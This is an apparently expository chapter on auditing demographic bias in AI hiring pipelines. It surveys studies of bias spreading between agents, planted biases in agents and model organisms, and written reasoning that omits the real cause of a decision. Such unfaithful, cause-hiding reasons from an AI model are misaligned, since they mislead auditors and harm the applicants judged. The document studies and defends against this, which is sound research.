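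In hiring, an offset has a more serious limitation, because it balances groups without repairing the decisions about individuals. Suppose an embedder passes 50% of women and 40% of men, and a language model then passes 40% of the women and 50% of the men who reach it. Overall, 20% of each group passes. But a woman with an excellent résumé would have passed the embedder without its bias, and she still loses points because of the language model's bias. The women who benefit are weaker candidates near the embedder's cut-off. A balanced total may be enough for the owner of a system that names famous athletes, but an employer has more reason to correct the language model itself and to use an offset only until it can do so.

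## Tracing a bias along a chain of models

In the hiring pipeline, each model reads the résumé but not the other models' conclusions. Suppose the firm replaces its single language model with three that run in sequence. The first assesses the candidate, the second reads that assessment and writes its own, and the third reads both and decides. Developers call this a *multi-agent system* and each model, with its own instructions, an *agent*. If the first agent underrates a woman, the next might correct the mistake, repeat it or make it worse. Mathematical results on composition can't show which will happen, because they mostly assume that components decide independently.

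### Preferences that grow from agent to agent

Li, Gao and Wang (2026), in *Aligned Agents, Biased Swarm*, measured what happens to a preference as it passes between agents. They took 70 scenarios, such as granting a visa or allocating a kidney, from an existing discrimination test. The original questions are yes-or-no and concern one person, and current models usually give the same answer whoever the person is. Li and colleagues instead put three people of different ages, genders and races in each scenario. Each agent had to divide a probability of 1 among the three and give a reason.

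They treat an equal split as the unbiased answer and measure the distance from it with the *Gini coefficient*, which economists use for income inequality. For three options, the calculation in their worked examples amounts to:

G = (2/3) · (highest probability − lowest probability)

An equal split scores 0. Probabilities of 0.6, 0.2 and 0.2 score 0.27, and 0.7, 0.2 and 0.1 score 0.40. (The paper also gives a general formula with a different divisor, which would make every value one and a half times as large.)

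In the simplest experiment, four identical agents answered in turn, and each read the reasons of all the agents before it. The table shows the average coefficient for five of the eight models.

| Model | First agent | Fourth agent |
|---|---|---|
| DeepSeek-R1 | 0.270 | 0.384 |
| Qwen-Max | 0.140 | 0.212 |
| GPT-4o-mini | 0.099 | 0.163 |
| GPT-4o | 0.077 | 0.109 |
| Gemini-1.5-pro | 0.149 | 0.119 |

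The coefficient rose in seven of the eight models and fell in Gemini-1.5-pro. The average gap between the most and least favoured person grew from about 40 to 58 percentage points for DeepSeek-R1 and from 12 to 16 for GPT-4o.

Li and colleagues attribute the growth to the models' tendency to agree with what they read. The first agent leans slightly towards one person, perhaps by chance, and writes a reason for it. Later agents treat that reason as evidence. In one DeepSeek-R1 example, the favoured person's probability rose from 0.5 to 0.6 and then 0.7, and the later reasons repeated much of the first one's wording. In line with this explanation, preferences in two DeepSeek models grew more when each agent read all the earlier opinions than when it read only the previous one.

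Giving the agents different professions or tasks did not reliably stop the bias from growing. With DeepSeek-V3, an agent told to evaluate the others' analyses reduced the coefficient from 0.147 to 0.091, but the summarising agent after it raised it back to 0.148.

Mixing models did not prevent the growth either. In a densely connected system of DeepSeek-R1 and GPT-4o-mini agents, the coefficient reached 1.44 times its starting value after four rounds, compared with 2.04 times for GPT-4o-mini alone and 1.20 times for DeepSeek-R1 alone. DeepSeek-R1 started about three times as high as GPT-4o-mini, so the ratios do not show how strong each preference was. The test covered only one pair of models, so other mixtures might still prevent the growth.

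### Whether a stronger preference is an unfair one

The Gini coefficient measures how strongly an agent prefers some people over others, regardless of who they are. A chain that favoured a man in half the scenarios and a woman in the other half could score the same as one that always favoured the man. The coefficient can also rise without changing the decision. If the probabilities go from 0.4, 0.3 and 0.3 to 0.6, 0.2 and 0.2, the same person still comes first. The change would matter mainly in a system that compares the probability with a cut-off.

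An equal split is also not always the right answer. In the kidney scenario, the patients are 50, 80 and 90 years old, and the agents favoured the youngest because he would probably benefit for longest. People may disagree about whether age should count, but this preference differs from an arbitrary one that grows by repetition. In a scenario about a job offer, only one of the three candidates' descriptions mentions launching a diversity initiative, and the agents gave this as a reason for choosing that candidate. In a scenario about suspending a user's account, the agents had to say whom to "prioritize", so it is unclear whether the preferred person gained or lost. The prompts also told the agents to consider age, race and gender, which a hiring firm's prompt should not do.

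Li and colleagues did check the direction of the bias for one system, a chain of DeepSeek-V3 agents, and found that its final choices favoured younger people, women and Black people. This is better evidence of a group bias than the coefficient is, but it describes only the last agent's choices, and the first agent may already have preferred the same groups.

Decisions with known correct answers allow a more direct test. In *Emergent Bias and Fairness in Multi-Agent Decision Systems*, Madigan, Kamalaruban and colleagues (2025) built 20 panels, each made up of three different models. The models discussed each case until they agreed or had talked for five rounds. Twelve panels predicted whether people earned more than $50,000, and eight predicted credit risk. The researchers compared each panel's gaps between men and women with those of its individual members.

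The median panel was slightly fairer than its members on most measures. The gap in accuracy shrank by 3% on income and 8% on credit, while the gap in *precision*, the share of positive predictions that are correct, grew by 6% and 10%. But in one in twenty comparisons, the accuracy gap grew by at least 38% on income or 45% on credit. These percentages can be misleadingly large when a member's own gap is close to zero. In one income panel, the members' accuracy gaps were 10.8 to 11.5 percentage points, and the panel's was 13.3 or 13.6, depending on how the discussion worked. The income data had only 488 records, so some differences of this size could be due to chance.

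Discussion therefore doesn't usually make decisions less fair to men or women, even though it can make preferences stronger.

### Planting a known bias

When a bias arises on its own in a chain, an auditor can't easily tell where it began, because every answer depends on earlier ones. Chataigner, Arzaghi and colleagues (2026), in *Corrupting Ties*, avoid this problem by planting a bias whose content and position they know, a method they call *bias injection*. It works as follows:

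1. Run the system on a set of cases and record every agent's decision.
2. Replace one agent's answer with a prepared biased answer.
3. Run the same cases again with the same random seeds, and let the other agents respond normally.
4. Compare the two runs, both for each later agent and for the final decision.
5. Repeat with the biased answer in another position.

*Decision divergence* is the share of cases in which the decision differs between the two runs. *Bias adoption* is the share of cases that changed to the planted answer minus the share that changed away from it. Suppose 200 of 1,000 decisions change, 150 to the planted answer and 50 away from it. Divergence is 20%, and adoption is 10 percentage points. If 100 had changed in each direction, divergence would still be 20%, but adoption would be zero.

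The researchers also compared clean runs with one another to measure the instability floor, the rate at which decisions change without a planted answer. These runs hardly differed for the Gemma models and Qwen3-8B, but for other Qwen models they differed in up to 39% of decisions on one dataset.

The experiments used five identical agents, connected in five layouts:

| Layout | What the agents read | Who decides |
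|---|---|---|
| Fully connected | Each answers alone, then reads the other four | Majority vote |
| Mesh | Each answers alone, then reads three others | Majority vote |
| Star | Four outer agents read the central agent's answer and reply to it | Central agent |
| Chain | Each reads only the agent before it | Last agent |
| Cycle | As in a chain, but the first agent then reads the last | First agent |

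The agents used open-weight Qwen and Gemma models with 8 to 35 billion parameters. They predicted whether a person earned more than $50,000, would reoffend within two years or would return to hospital within 30 days. Each of the three datasets had 1,000 records, balanced by gender and correct answer. The planted answer was always "true" for men and "false" for women, with a stereotype as the reason, such as that a woman could not earn more than $50,000 because she was a woman.

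### Sensitive chains and stable networks

Planted answers had a much larger effect in chains and cycles than in densely connected networks. With Qwen3-8B, a single planted answer increased the equal opportunity difference by up to 0.70 in a chain and 0.61 in a cycle. In the fully connected network, the largest increase was 0.25, which required planted answers from four of the five agents; one to three planted answers changed few decisions.

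Several features of the dense networks could explain their stability. Each agent answers alone before it reads anything, it then reads several answers instead of one, and the final vote can stay the same even when some agents change their answers. In one mesh test of Qwen3-8B with four planted answers, 10% of the agents' decisions changed but only 5% of the final ones. The study did not vary these features separately, but the star gives some indication of what matters. Its central agent also answers alone first. It almost never changed its answer when one to three outer agents were biased, but it changed about 13.5% of its decisions when all four were. In the chain, an agent has no earlier answer of its own and reads only one other agent's answer. There, a planted answer from either of the first two agents changed 25% or 32% of the next agent's decisions.

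The effect of a planted answer also depends on which agent gives it. A planted answer from the star's central agent changed about 27% of the outer agents' decisions. In a chain, planting the answer nearer the end generally had more effect. For the larger Gemma model, average divergence rose from 17% when the first agent was biased to 30% when the fourth was. Part of this rise may be due to distance, because the average includes more distant agents when the answer is planted early.

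In the cycle, the first agent was affected more when the bias reached it indirectly, which was less expected. This agent reads the fifth agent directly, and changed about 14% of its final decisions when the fifth gave the planted answer. It changed 28% when the fourth agent gave that answer and the fifth passed the bias on in its own words. Chataigner and colleagues suggest that a crude stereotype may be easy to reject, while a paraphrase of it is harder to recognise. If so, tests with crude statements could underestimate the effect of subtle ones.

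### Four responses to a planted bias

Chataigner and colleagues combine divergence and adoption to distinguish four patterns:

- *Insensitive*: few decisions change. The larger Gemma model behaved this way in dense networks.
- *Sensitive but undirected*: many decisions change, but about as many move away from the bias as towards it. The smaller Gemma model did this in chains and cycles.
- *Bias-adopting*: many decisions change, mostly to the planted answer, as with Qwen3-8B.
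- *Bias-counteracting*: many decisions change, mostly away from the planted answer. The larger Gemma model did this in chains and cycles.

The larger Gemma model appears twice, so the pattern belongs to a combination of model and layout and not to the model alone.

To check whether Qwen3-8B was following the bias or reacting to any planted text, the researchers planted random answers with reasons unrelated to gender. These often changed more decisions than the biased answers did, but adoption stayed close to zero. The content of the biased answers therefore determined the direction of the changes, but much of the instability would have occurred with other content too.

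An auditor who looked only at group measures would have missed the undirected pattern. When Chataigner and colleagues planted a bias in the fourth agent of a chain of smaller Gemma models, up to 20% of final decisions flipped, but the equal opportunity difference hardly moved. Suppose a system correctly identifies 150 of 250 high-earning women. After the bias is planted, it misses 25 of those 150 and correctly identifies 25 it had missed before. Its true positive rate for women is still 60%, although 50 of the 250 women, or 20%, received a different answer. Neither gender has to do worse on average, but a person's result now depends on an irrelevant statement by another agent.

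### Agents that reject gender and still reverse

The researchers also read the reasons that Qwen3-8B agents wrote for their decisions on the income data. They read 50 cases from the star and cycle and 57 more from the cycle, all chosen because a correct decision had flipped in the direction of the planted bias.

In the clean runs, agents had cited women's education, working hours and capital gains as evidence of a high income. After reading the biased answer, they dismissed the same facts as insufficient. For men, they accepted facts that they had previously found too weak. Some agents explicitly rejected gender as a reason and still reversed their decision. Because the researchers selected cases that had flipped, the sample can't show how often this happens. But it does show that a statement rejecting bias is poor evidence that the decision is unaffected, as with the written reasons of single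 models. Comparing an agent's reasons across the two runs is more informative, because it reveals that the agent applied a different standard of evidence to the same person's record.

### Limits of the planted statements

All five agents in each network used the same model, had the same task and read the same record. A hiring system would more likely give its agents different jobs, such as checking experience or summarising references. The records were simple tables with yes-or-no answers, which leave less room for interpretation than a résumé. The planted statements were far cruder than what a recruiter or a modern model would normally write.

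*Homogenization in Multi-Agent Systems* (Ganesh, Wilson and colleagues, 2026) addresses some of these limits by planting a bias in another way. The researchers secretly instructed one member of a four-agent hiring panel to favour candidates according to stereotypes and to justify its scores in professional terms. The panel scored 8,000 résumé variants that signalled gender and ethnicity through languages, volunteering and hobbies. The instructions applied in only two of the five rounds, but the bias spread to the other agents and remained after the instructions ended, even when each agent used a different model.

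All members of this panel read one another's assessments, so dense connections do not always protect against bias. *Bias Amplification in Multi-Agent Network* (Berjawi, Fenza and Khatoun, 2026) found something similar with 50 connected agents that discussed policy. When four agents never gave up an extreme view on AI regulation, the others moved towards it an average of 0.68 steps on a five-step scale, compared with 0.02 without such agents. On the other three topics, opinions drifted by 0.66 to 0.78 steps even without them, so the minority caused only part of the movement there. The test concerned opinions, not decisions about people, and used one small model.

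Ganesh and colleagues also found that a bias planted early influenced the final result more than one planted late, the opposite of the usual pattern in Chataigner's chains. The difference probably comes from what happens after the bias is planted. In a chain, an early bias passes through several new agents, each of which can correct it. In the panel, the same agents keep revising their scores by smaller amounts each round, so their opinions have already settled by the time a late bias is planted.

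One disadvantage of planting a bias by instruction is that a model may follow the instruction only partly. Wu, Jiang and colleagues (2026), in *Examining Agents' Bias Amplification versus Suppression in Multi-Agent Systems*, told agents to favour one gender when predicting which students would pass a course. They measured the effect by adding the fall in the favoured group's predicted failure rate to the rise in the other group's. With a single agent told to favour girls in mathematics, this sum was 0.09 for GPT-5.4 and 0.39 for Gemini 3. A low result in a multi-agent system might therefore mean that the other agents resisted the bias or that little bias entered the system. Replacing the model's answer, rather than instructing the model, removes this uncertainty.

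The same study shows why an auditor should also plant a bias in several places at once. One system combined three agents with a conventional statistical predictor and sent a case to the judging agent only when the predictor and the language model disagreed. With Gemini 3, biasing the three agents one at a time gave effects of 0.08, 0.10 and 0.01. Biasing all three together gave 0.37, about twice the sum of those effects. The biased predictions caused more disagreements, which sent more cases to a judge that was also biased.

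### Why the two main studies are compatible

Li and colleagues often saw bias grow most in fully connected systems, which Chataigner and colleagues found among the most stable. The findings conflict partly because the two studies use "fully connected" for different designs. In Li's version, information flows one way, from an initial judge through two pairs of agents to a summariser, so the judge's first preference can reach everyone. In Chataigner's, all five agents form their own view first and vote at the end.

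The studies also measure different things. If discussion raises an agent's confidence in an answer from 60% to 90%, its preference is much stronger, but its decision hasn't changed, so divergence is zero. Agents that strongly agree with one another may also be harder for a single biased agent to sway. The tendency to agree could therefore both strengthen a shared preference and make the agents more resistant to a planted one.

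Chataigner's method compares a system with its own clean run, so it doesn't measure bias the system already had. If a system already answered "true" for every man and "false" for every woman, it could show no divergence when an auditor planted those same answers. The hiring firm would therefore need a paired test to find out whether its three agents treat Daniel and Danielle differently, and planted answers to find out which agent could spread a new bias to the others.

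## What intermediate steps reveal about a bias

If a single model reads a résumé and answers yes or no, an auditor can examine only the answer. A pipeline also produces a list of retrieved résumés, a set of entailment verdicts and a paragraph of reasons, which should make an inherited bias easier to expose. The owner can log every step, so the evidence still exists when a rejected applicant complains. People can check a step without understanding the model behind it. For example, anyone can read a résumé and judge whether it shows three years of payroll work. If a step is faulty, the owner can replace the component responsible and keep the rest.

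This argument is much stronger for *required steps*, which the system must go through to reach a result, than for *written reasons*, which a model produces alongside its decision. Retrieved lists, entailment verdicts and extracted fields (such as a number of years copied from a résumé) are required steps. Even a strong résumé can't lead to an interview if it is missing from the retrieved list.

A written reason isn't tied to a score in this way. A language model writes one word at a time, and each word depends only on the text before it. In the hiring pipeline, the model gives its score and then explains it, so the explanation can't have influenced the score. If the model gave its reasons first, they could influence the score, but the score still wouldn't have to follow from them.

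### Finding a fault in the hiring pipeline's logs

In the earlier test of 1,000 pairs of résumés, 60 pairs led to an interview only under the man's name and 30 only under the woman's. The final decisions show that names matter, but not which model is responsible. If the firm has logged every step, it can look up where the rejected version of each of these 90 pairs dropped out. Suppose it finds the following:

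| Component | Rejected only the woman's version | Rejected only the man's version | Difference |
|---|---|---|---|
| Embedder | 14 | 12 | 2 |
| Entailment model | 38 | 10 | 28 |
| Language model | 8 | 8 | 0 |

The entailment model accounts for 28 of the 30 extra rejections of women. McNemar's test on the underlying counts, 38 against 10, gives a p-value far below 0.001. The firm can learn this without any new runs, whereas swapping each component in turn would take three more tests.

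The firm can use the logs to locate the fault more precisely. If 31 of the 38 women failed on the requirement of three years' payroll experience, rewording that requirement may be cheaper than changing supplier. To check the diagnosis, the firm can copy the verdict from the man's version into the woman's run and let the pipeline continue. If she now gets an interview, correcting the verdict is enough; if she doesn't, the language model also treats her differently.

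That last possibility is easy to miss in ordinary logs. When the entailment model rejects a woman, the language model never scores her, so the equal numbers in the bottom row describe only the applicants who reached the language model. To get the missing scores, the firm can turn off the cut-offs during a test and run every model on every résumé.

A reviewer learns much less from reading the log entries one at a time. Suppose Danielle's résumé says "ran payroll, 2019 to 2024, part-time from 2021", and the entailment model leaves the three-year requirement open. A reviewer would probably accept this, because part-time work may not add up to three full years. The reviewer would also accept the opposite verdict on Daniel's identical résumé, because five calendar years is more than three. Only comparing the two entries shows that the model read the woman's résumé more strictly. Checking entries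 one at a time works best for plain errors and worst in unclear cases, where Sivakumar and colleagues found the largest biases.

### Reasons that leave out the cause

*Language Models Don't Always Say What They Think* (Turpin, Michael and colleagues, 2023) was an early demonstration that written reasons can omit what influenced an answer. According to *Question Decomposition Improves the Faithfulness of Model-Generated Reasoning* (Radhakrishnan, Nguyen and colleagues, 2023), models in that study wrote step-by-step reasoning to justify answers biased against certain demographic groups, without mentioning the bias. In one of the study's tests with artificial cues, the correct answer to every worked example was "A". Claude 1.0's accuracy with step-by-step reasoning then fell by 4.7 percentage points on other questions, and the reasoning almost never mentioned the pattern.

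Those models are long out of date, but researchers still use the same basic test. They add a cue, see whether the answer changes, and check whether the reasoning mentions the cue. *Can We Trust AI Explanations?* (2026) cites later work in which models trained to reason wrote that they saw no hint in a question, although the hint had influenced their answers. *Is Chain-of-Thought Really Not Explainability?* (2025) argues instead that reasoning can be faithful without mentioning a hint.

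The most relevant early evidence on hiring comes from Karvonen and Marks (2025), *Robustly Improving LLM Fairness in Realistic Settings via Interpretability*. They changed the names on real résumés from information technology workers and asked models whether to interview each candidate. Every prompt included one of four anti-bias instructions. With a simple prompt, four open-weight models showed racial gaps below 2 percentage points.

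The researchers then made the prompt more realistic by adding a company's name, location and description of its culture. With text from Meta's careers pages, GPT-4o, Claude 4 Sonnet and Gemini 2.5 Flash favoured Black candidates by 6 to 9 points. The largest gap on race or gender was about 12 points when averaged over the four instructions, but it reached 15 for some combinations of model, company text and instruction. The gaps always favoured Black and female candidates. Removing the phrases about diversity from Meta's text made little difference.

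The racial gap disappeared when the researchers asked the models to reason briefly before deciding. It came back when they also told the models to accept only the top 10% of candidates. In conditions with a significant gap, neither a keyword search nor a review by GPT-4o found any mention of race or gender in the models' reasoning.

Karvonen and Marks then examined Claude 4 Sonnet with its built-in reasoning switched on, in a scenario where it favoured Black and female candidates by 10 to 11 points. For 63 résumés, the decision changed with the name, and the reasoning never acknowledged a demographic factor. The true rate of acknowledgement could still be as high as about 5%, but a reviewer who relied on these mentions to detect the bias would miss nearly every case.

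A further experiment gives some evidence that demographic information inside a model causes such gaps. Karvonen and Marks found the direction *u* in a model's internal activations that best separates the two groups, and changed each activation *v* as follows:

v′ = v − (v · u − b) · u

Here *b* is the midpoint between the groups. The change gives every text the value *b* along that direction, so the model can no longer use the direction to tell the groups apart. This reduced the gaps to below 2.5 points in every test. The method requires access to the weights, so the researchers applied it to open-weight models, while most of the written reasoning they had searched came from commercial models.

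### An automatic search for omitted factors

Karvonen and Marks had to choose in advance which attributes to test. Arcuschin and colleagues automated this choice, so that the search could also find biases nobody had thought of. Their procedure works as follows:

1. Software sorts the task's inputs, such as loan applications, into ten groups of similar texts and picks three from each.
2. A language model reads these 30 inputs, but not the tested model's decisions, and proposes attributes that might matter. It also writes instructions for adding each attribute to a text, removing it, and recognising it in written reasoning.
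3. Another model discards attributes whose edits would change something else as well. This step removed 42% of the proposals.
4. The tested model decides on the original inputs. The procedure drops any attribute that the reasoning cites in more than 30% of cases.
5. The tested model decides on paired versions of the inputs, starting with 20 from each group and doubling the number at each stage. The procedure stops early when the evidence is already strong or a significant result has become very unlikely.
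6. McNemar's test, with a correction for the number of attributes, shows which ones shift decisions.

Only pairs with different decisions count towards the final citation rate. If *D* is the set of these flipped pairs, the reasoning leaves a bias unverbalized when:

(1/|D|) · Σ V(pair) ≤ 0.30

*V* is 1 if the reasoning for either version cites the attribute as a factor, and 0 otherwise. Repeating a fact from the application doesn't count as citing it, but dismissing the fact as irrelevant does.

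The researchers also ran the procedure on 2,500 loan applications and 1,500 university applications, using the same seven models as in the hiring task. The shifts ranged from 1.5 to 6 percentage points across all three tasks, and from about 3 to 5 in hiring alone. Besides race and gender, the search found attributes that a conventional fairness test would probably omit. Three models approved more loans when the application suggested good English, and two of these also favoured a formal tone.

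In the clearest loan example, the two applications differed only in one sentence about the applicant's religion. Claude Sonnet 4 rejected one, giving the debt-to-income ratio as the reason. It approved the other, with the explanation that the applicant's creditworthiness outweighed the same ratio. Each explanation is reasonable on its own, and neither gives religion as a reason. Only 12.4% of the responses where the decision flipped cited religion in their reasoning, even though mentioning a minority religion raised the approval rate by 3.7 points, as reported earlier.

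The 12.4% citation rate needs careful interpretation because some flips happen by chance. The reported effect and p-value imply roughly 350 flipped pairs, with about 93 more in one direction than the other. Religion may therefore have caused only about a quarter of the flips. A model that cited religion exactly when it changed the outcome could have a citation rate of about 26%, still below the 30% threshold. The observed rate is half that, so the reasoning probably did omit a real cause, but falling below the threshold does not prove it. This objection is weaker for Claude 4 Sonnet's 63 résumés. If names had caused even a quarter of those flips, reasoning that disclosed every cause would have mentioned names about 16 times.

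A model can also mention an attribute often and still be biased. GPT-4.1's reasoning mentioned one attribute related to race in 6% of ordinary cases, while Grok 4.1 Fast's mentioned it in 67.5%. Grok's reasoning treated demographic background as an advantage in university admissions and described it as irrelevant to loans. The procedure therefore reported few unverbalized biases for Grok, but that low count is weak evidence of how biased its decisions were. Training a model to reason did not reduce unverbalized biases on loans, where QwQ-32B and a related model without that training had the same number.

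To check the method, the researchers instructed Gemma 3 27B to apply known biases and either hide or state them. The method detected 85% of the hidden biases and correctly excluded all the stated ones. Judging whether the reasoning cited an attribute was harder. The model that did this agreed with the human annotators, two of the paper's authors, on 84% of 100 samples, and its errors mostly led it to exclude real unverbalized biases. The method can't find attributes that nobody proposes, and it misses cases where the reasoning cites a substitute for the attribute, such as a hobby more common among women. The hiring test covered only software engineering, so the same models might favour men for other jobs.

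### Answers that bypass the reasoning

Sathyanarayanan, Nagarsekar and Rathore (2026), in *Bypassing the Rationale*, tested directly whether an answer depends on the reasoning before it. They ran models with and without reasoning. In the run with reasoning, they then replaced the activations at the positions of the reasoning text with activations from the run without it. As a control, they did the same at random other positions. Leaving aside two small thresholds that suppress noise, the score for each layer of the model is:

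CMI = max(0, Δ_reasoning − Δ_control) / (Δ_reasoning + Δ_control)

The Chain-of-thought Mediation Index (CMI) is calculated from falls in the log probability of the answer, each written as Δ. Falls of 0.6 and 0.2 would give a score of 0.5. A score near 0 suggests that the answer does not depend on the reasoning.

The average over all layers was 0.082 for Phi-4-mini-reasoning and 0.0065 for Phi-4, a model nearly four times as large but with no special training in reasoning. Qwen3-4B scored 0. Scores were also close to 0 on questions about common misconceptions, and tended to be higher for sums that needed several steps. This agrees with Karvonen and Marks's suggestion that reasoning is more faithful when a model needs it to reach the answer. When screening résumés, a model can easily accept or reject a candidate first and generate an acceptable reason afterwards.

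The scores probably understate how much models use their reasoning. Information can move from the reasoning text to other positions in an early layer, and replacing the original positions after that has no effect. When reasoning mattered, it mattered in only a few layers, which also lowers the average. The comparison between models used 20 prompts and small models, and none of the tasks concerned social bias.

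Group differences inside a model can also leave no trace in its output. Fuentes and Mueller (2026), in *Who Do Language Models Think Is Competent?*, computed a steering vector *e* from the difference between a model's activations on an expert's sentences and on a beginner's. A text with activations *h* gets the score:

E = h · e / ‖e‖

Shifting Llama 3 8B's activations against this direction cut its hiring rate from 95.3% to 41.2%, so the direction affects decisions. In a separate test with work-related questions, adding a demographic detail about the user sometimes changed the internal score but not the reading level of the answer. A new task or a stricter cut-off could turn such an internal difference into a bias in output.

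### Checkers that accept a coherent but biased argument

A firm could have another model check whether the written reasons support the decision. Chang and Geng (2026) tested this kind of checker in *RAudit*. It is not given the correct answer and only compares each conclusion with the steps before it.

Checking a model's intermediate steps against its final answer works well when the two conflict. In one case, Llama 3.3 70B correctly added 20 and 25 to get 45, then answered 50 because the user had suggested it. The model corrected itself after a checker flagged the contradiction. Over 500 arithmetic problems, wrong suggestions reduced this model's accuracy from 96.2% to 90.2%, and a firmly worded check raised it to 96.6%.

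The checker was less useful for questions about cause and effect. It detected 77% to 91% of errors, depending on the model, but about half of the detected errors remained after the model revised its answer. In 51 cases, no form of checking helped with any model. The reasoning in these cases had a valid structure, but its content consistently led to the wrong conclusion, so there was no contradiction to find.

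This study did not cover demographic bias, but the two loan explanations would cause the same difficulty. A high debt ratio can support rejection, and good creditworthiness can support approval, so a checker that reads each explanation separately has nothing to correct. The measured results also depend on the judge. Claude 3.5 Sonnet appeared to give up 17% of its correct answers under criticism when GPT-4o was the judge, and 33% when the stronger GPT-5.2 judged the same responses.

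### Recovering planted clinical biases

Researchers can also plant biases in models to test how well an auditor finds them. In *How to Train Your Model Organism*, Wang, Bau and Wallace (2026) trained versions of Llama 3.1 8B to each have one of three biases on medical exam questions: diagnosing rheumatoid arthritis when the patient was a woman, choosing aggressive treatment when the patient was young, or choosing a low dose when the patient was Asian. They trained only the choice of answer, so they did not influence how the models explained it. The bias was strong enough to study in 163 versions.

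They then asked the models to reason step by step, and another model judged how often the reasoning used the planted attribute when the answer was biased. The average rates were 79% for race, 44% for gender and 9% for age. A separate AI auditor received ten sample answers from each model and could ask further questions, including about patients it invented. It described the race bias most accurately and the age bias least accurately. Audits tended to be more successful for models whose reasoning used the attribute more often, with a correlation of 0.79 across all the models.

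Much of that correlation may come from differences between the three biases, some of which may be harder to find for other reasons, but the simplest explanation is that the auditor found the biases that appeared in the reasoning. It used an average of only 3.4 of its 15 turns, although it could have changed a patient's age and asked the same question again. Tools that examine a model's activations helped the auditor find the race bias, but one of them made the age bias harder to find. In one audit, that tool led a model to mention a drug that was not in the case, and the auditor investigated the drug and never tested age.

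The high rate for race contrasts with the hiring studies, where the reasoning rarely or never mentioned it. In medicine, race can look like a legitimate reason. One model's stated reason for a low dose was that genetic differences might affect how a patient from Asia processes the drug. Giving race as a reason for a hiring decision would be much harder to defend, and developers train models to avoid such statements. If this explains the contrast, written reasons are most likely to omit a bias in the settings where that bias is least acceptable.

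### Splitting a decision into separate questions

The most encouraging evidence for explicit steps comes from Radhakrishnan and colleagues. They compared three ways for a model to work through a question:

- In ordinary step-by-step reasoning, the model writes its reasoning and then answers.
- In single-context decomposition, it writes smaller questions and answers them one after another in the same text.
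- In factored decomposition, it answers each smaller question in a fresh context, without seeing the original question, and then combines the answers.

The last method makes reasoning closer to a series of required steps. The researchers tested all three methods on 1,200 multiple-choice questions with a model from the Claude 1.3 generation. In one test, the user suggested a wrong answer. In another, the researchers inserted a mistake into the reasoning to see whether the final answer would change.

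| Method | Normal accuracy | Fall in accuracy after a wrong suggestion | Answers that changed after an inserted mistake |
|---|---|---|---|
| Step-by-step reasoning | 86.0% | 21.3 points | 9.6% |
| Single-context decomposition | 85.6% | 29.1 points | 28.7% |
| Factored decomposition | 81.8% | 9.2 points | 33.6% |

Separate contexts greatly reduced the influence of the wrong suggestion, because the suggestion was not in the model's context while it answered the smaller questions. They also lowered accuracy by about four points. Dividing the question without separating the contexts increased the suggestion's influence. In a third test, where the correct answer to every example was "A", the three methods performed about equally well.

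The hiring firm could apply this by asking a model only "Do the years 2019 to 2024 cover at least three years?", with no name attached. That would prevent the name from affecting this answer, but it would not help if the smaller question contained a clue, such as the name of a women's college. The name could still influence the model that combines the answers if that model saw the whole résumé. The study used one model from 2023 and did not test demographic attributes, so the size of the benefit in hiring is unknown.

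### Reducing a bias and revealing it

Whether reasoning reduces a bias is a separate question from whether it reveals one. With Meta's company text, asking for reasons removed the gap that Karvonen and Marks had measured. When the gap returned under a stricter instruction, the stated reasons did not reveal it.

Apsel and Jones (2026), in *Inference-Time Reasoning Selectively Reduces Implicit Social Bias in Large Language Models*, measured only the reduction. They gave models lists of words and asked them to attach a group to each, for example "Ben" or "Julia" to words about careers and families. The score is:

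score = (share of career words given to Ben) + (share of family words given to Julia) − 1

The bias score is 1 for complete stereotyping and 0 for an even split. Over 15 stereotypes, switching on reasoning reduced Claude Opus 4.1's average score from 0.589 to 0.181. OpenAI's GPT-4.1 scored 0.413 and its reasoning model o3 scored 0.130, but they are different models, so reasoning may not explain the whole difference. Scores hardly changed for Gemini 2.5 Flash (0.519 to 0.491) and Llama 3.3 70B (0.462 to 0.461). Reasoning did not reduce associations for words unrelated to social groups, which suggests that the improvement depends on how developers trained the models to handle stereotypes. A word test can't show whether reasoning would make hiring decisions fairer.

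Other studies found that bias can accumulate during reasoning. Luo, Maab and colleagues (2025), in *Investigating Thinking Behaviours of Reasoning-Based Language Models for Social Bias Mitigation*, used a benchmark called BBQ. A typical ambiguous question describes an older and a younger person and asks which of them struggles with technology, without giving enough information to answer. The correct response is "unknown". The bias score is the difference between the numbers of stereotyped and counter-stereotyped answers, ignoring its sign, as a percentage of all ambiguous questions. The study compared ordinary models with reasoning models built on the same families:

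| Model family | Bias on ambiguous questions, ordinary → reasoning | Accuracy on clear questions, ordinary → reasoning |
|---|---|---|
| Qwen 7B | 3.4 → 6.6 | 83.6% → 86.2% |
| Llama 8B | 7.1 → 7.9 | 87.7% → 90.5% |
| Qwen 32B | 1.0 → 5.2 | 89.7% → 95.4% |

The reasoning models did better when the text contained the answer but were more biased when it did not. They were trained differently, so reasoning itself may not have caused all of the increase in bias. When Luo and colleagues made two of the reasoning models answer without reasoning, accuracy fell by more than 10 points on average and bias increased. A firm therefore can't assume that switching off reasoning will make a model fairer.

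In these studies, the bias was often visible in the reasoning. People who read 300 examples for Luo and colleagues found that 85% repeated a stereotype as a justification and 74% introduced irrelevant information. In *Evaluating Social Biases in LLM Reasoning*, Wu, Tao and colleagues (2025) had GPT-4o rate each reasoning step for bias and found more biased steps before wrong answers. When they removed those steps and gave the remaining reasoning to other models, accuracy rose. This does not show that the stereotypes caused the errors, since the removed steps may also have been the ones that argued for the wrong answer. Some correct answers also came after biased steps, including cases where the model mentioned a stereotype and then rejected it.

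The form of the question probably explains why stereotypes are visible here but not in hiring. BBQ offers the groups as possible answers, so a model can hardly reason about the question without discussing them. A résumé contains many other facts that can justify hiring or rejecting the applicant. Finding stereotypes in BBQ reasoning is therefore weak evidence that a reviewer would find them in the reasons a model gives for rejecting applicants.

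### What to log and what to compare

A log should record enough to repeat each decision: the exact text each model received, the model's version, the prompt, the settings and the cut-offs. It should also include scores, because two applicants with the same verdict may have very different chances of keeping it if a cut-off changes.

| Step | What to log | What to compare |
|---|---|---|
| Retrieval | Similarity score and rank of every résumé, including those that dropped out | Scores and ranks of the two versions in each pair, especially near the cut-off |
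| Extracted fields | The extracted value and the passage it came from | Whether the same passage gives the same value under both names |
| Entailment | All three probabilities for each requirement | Verdicts and probabilities for each requirement separately |
| Language model | Score, full written reasons and the order in which the model wrote them | Scores across all pairs, and both sets of reasons side by side where the decision flipped |

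The firm should make the same comparisons between repeated runs of identical résumés, because some differences within a pair will be random. To find out how much a required step contributed, it can then copy that step's logged value from one version's run into the other's, as with Daniel's verdict.

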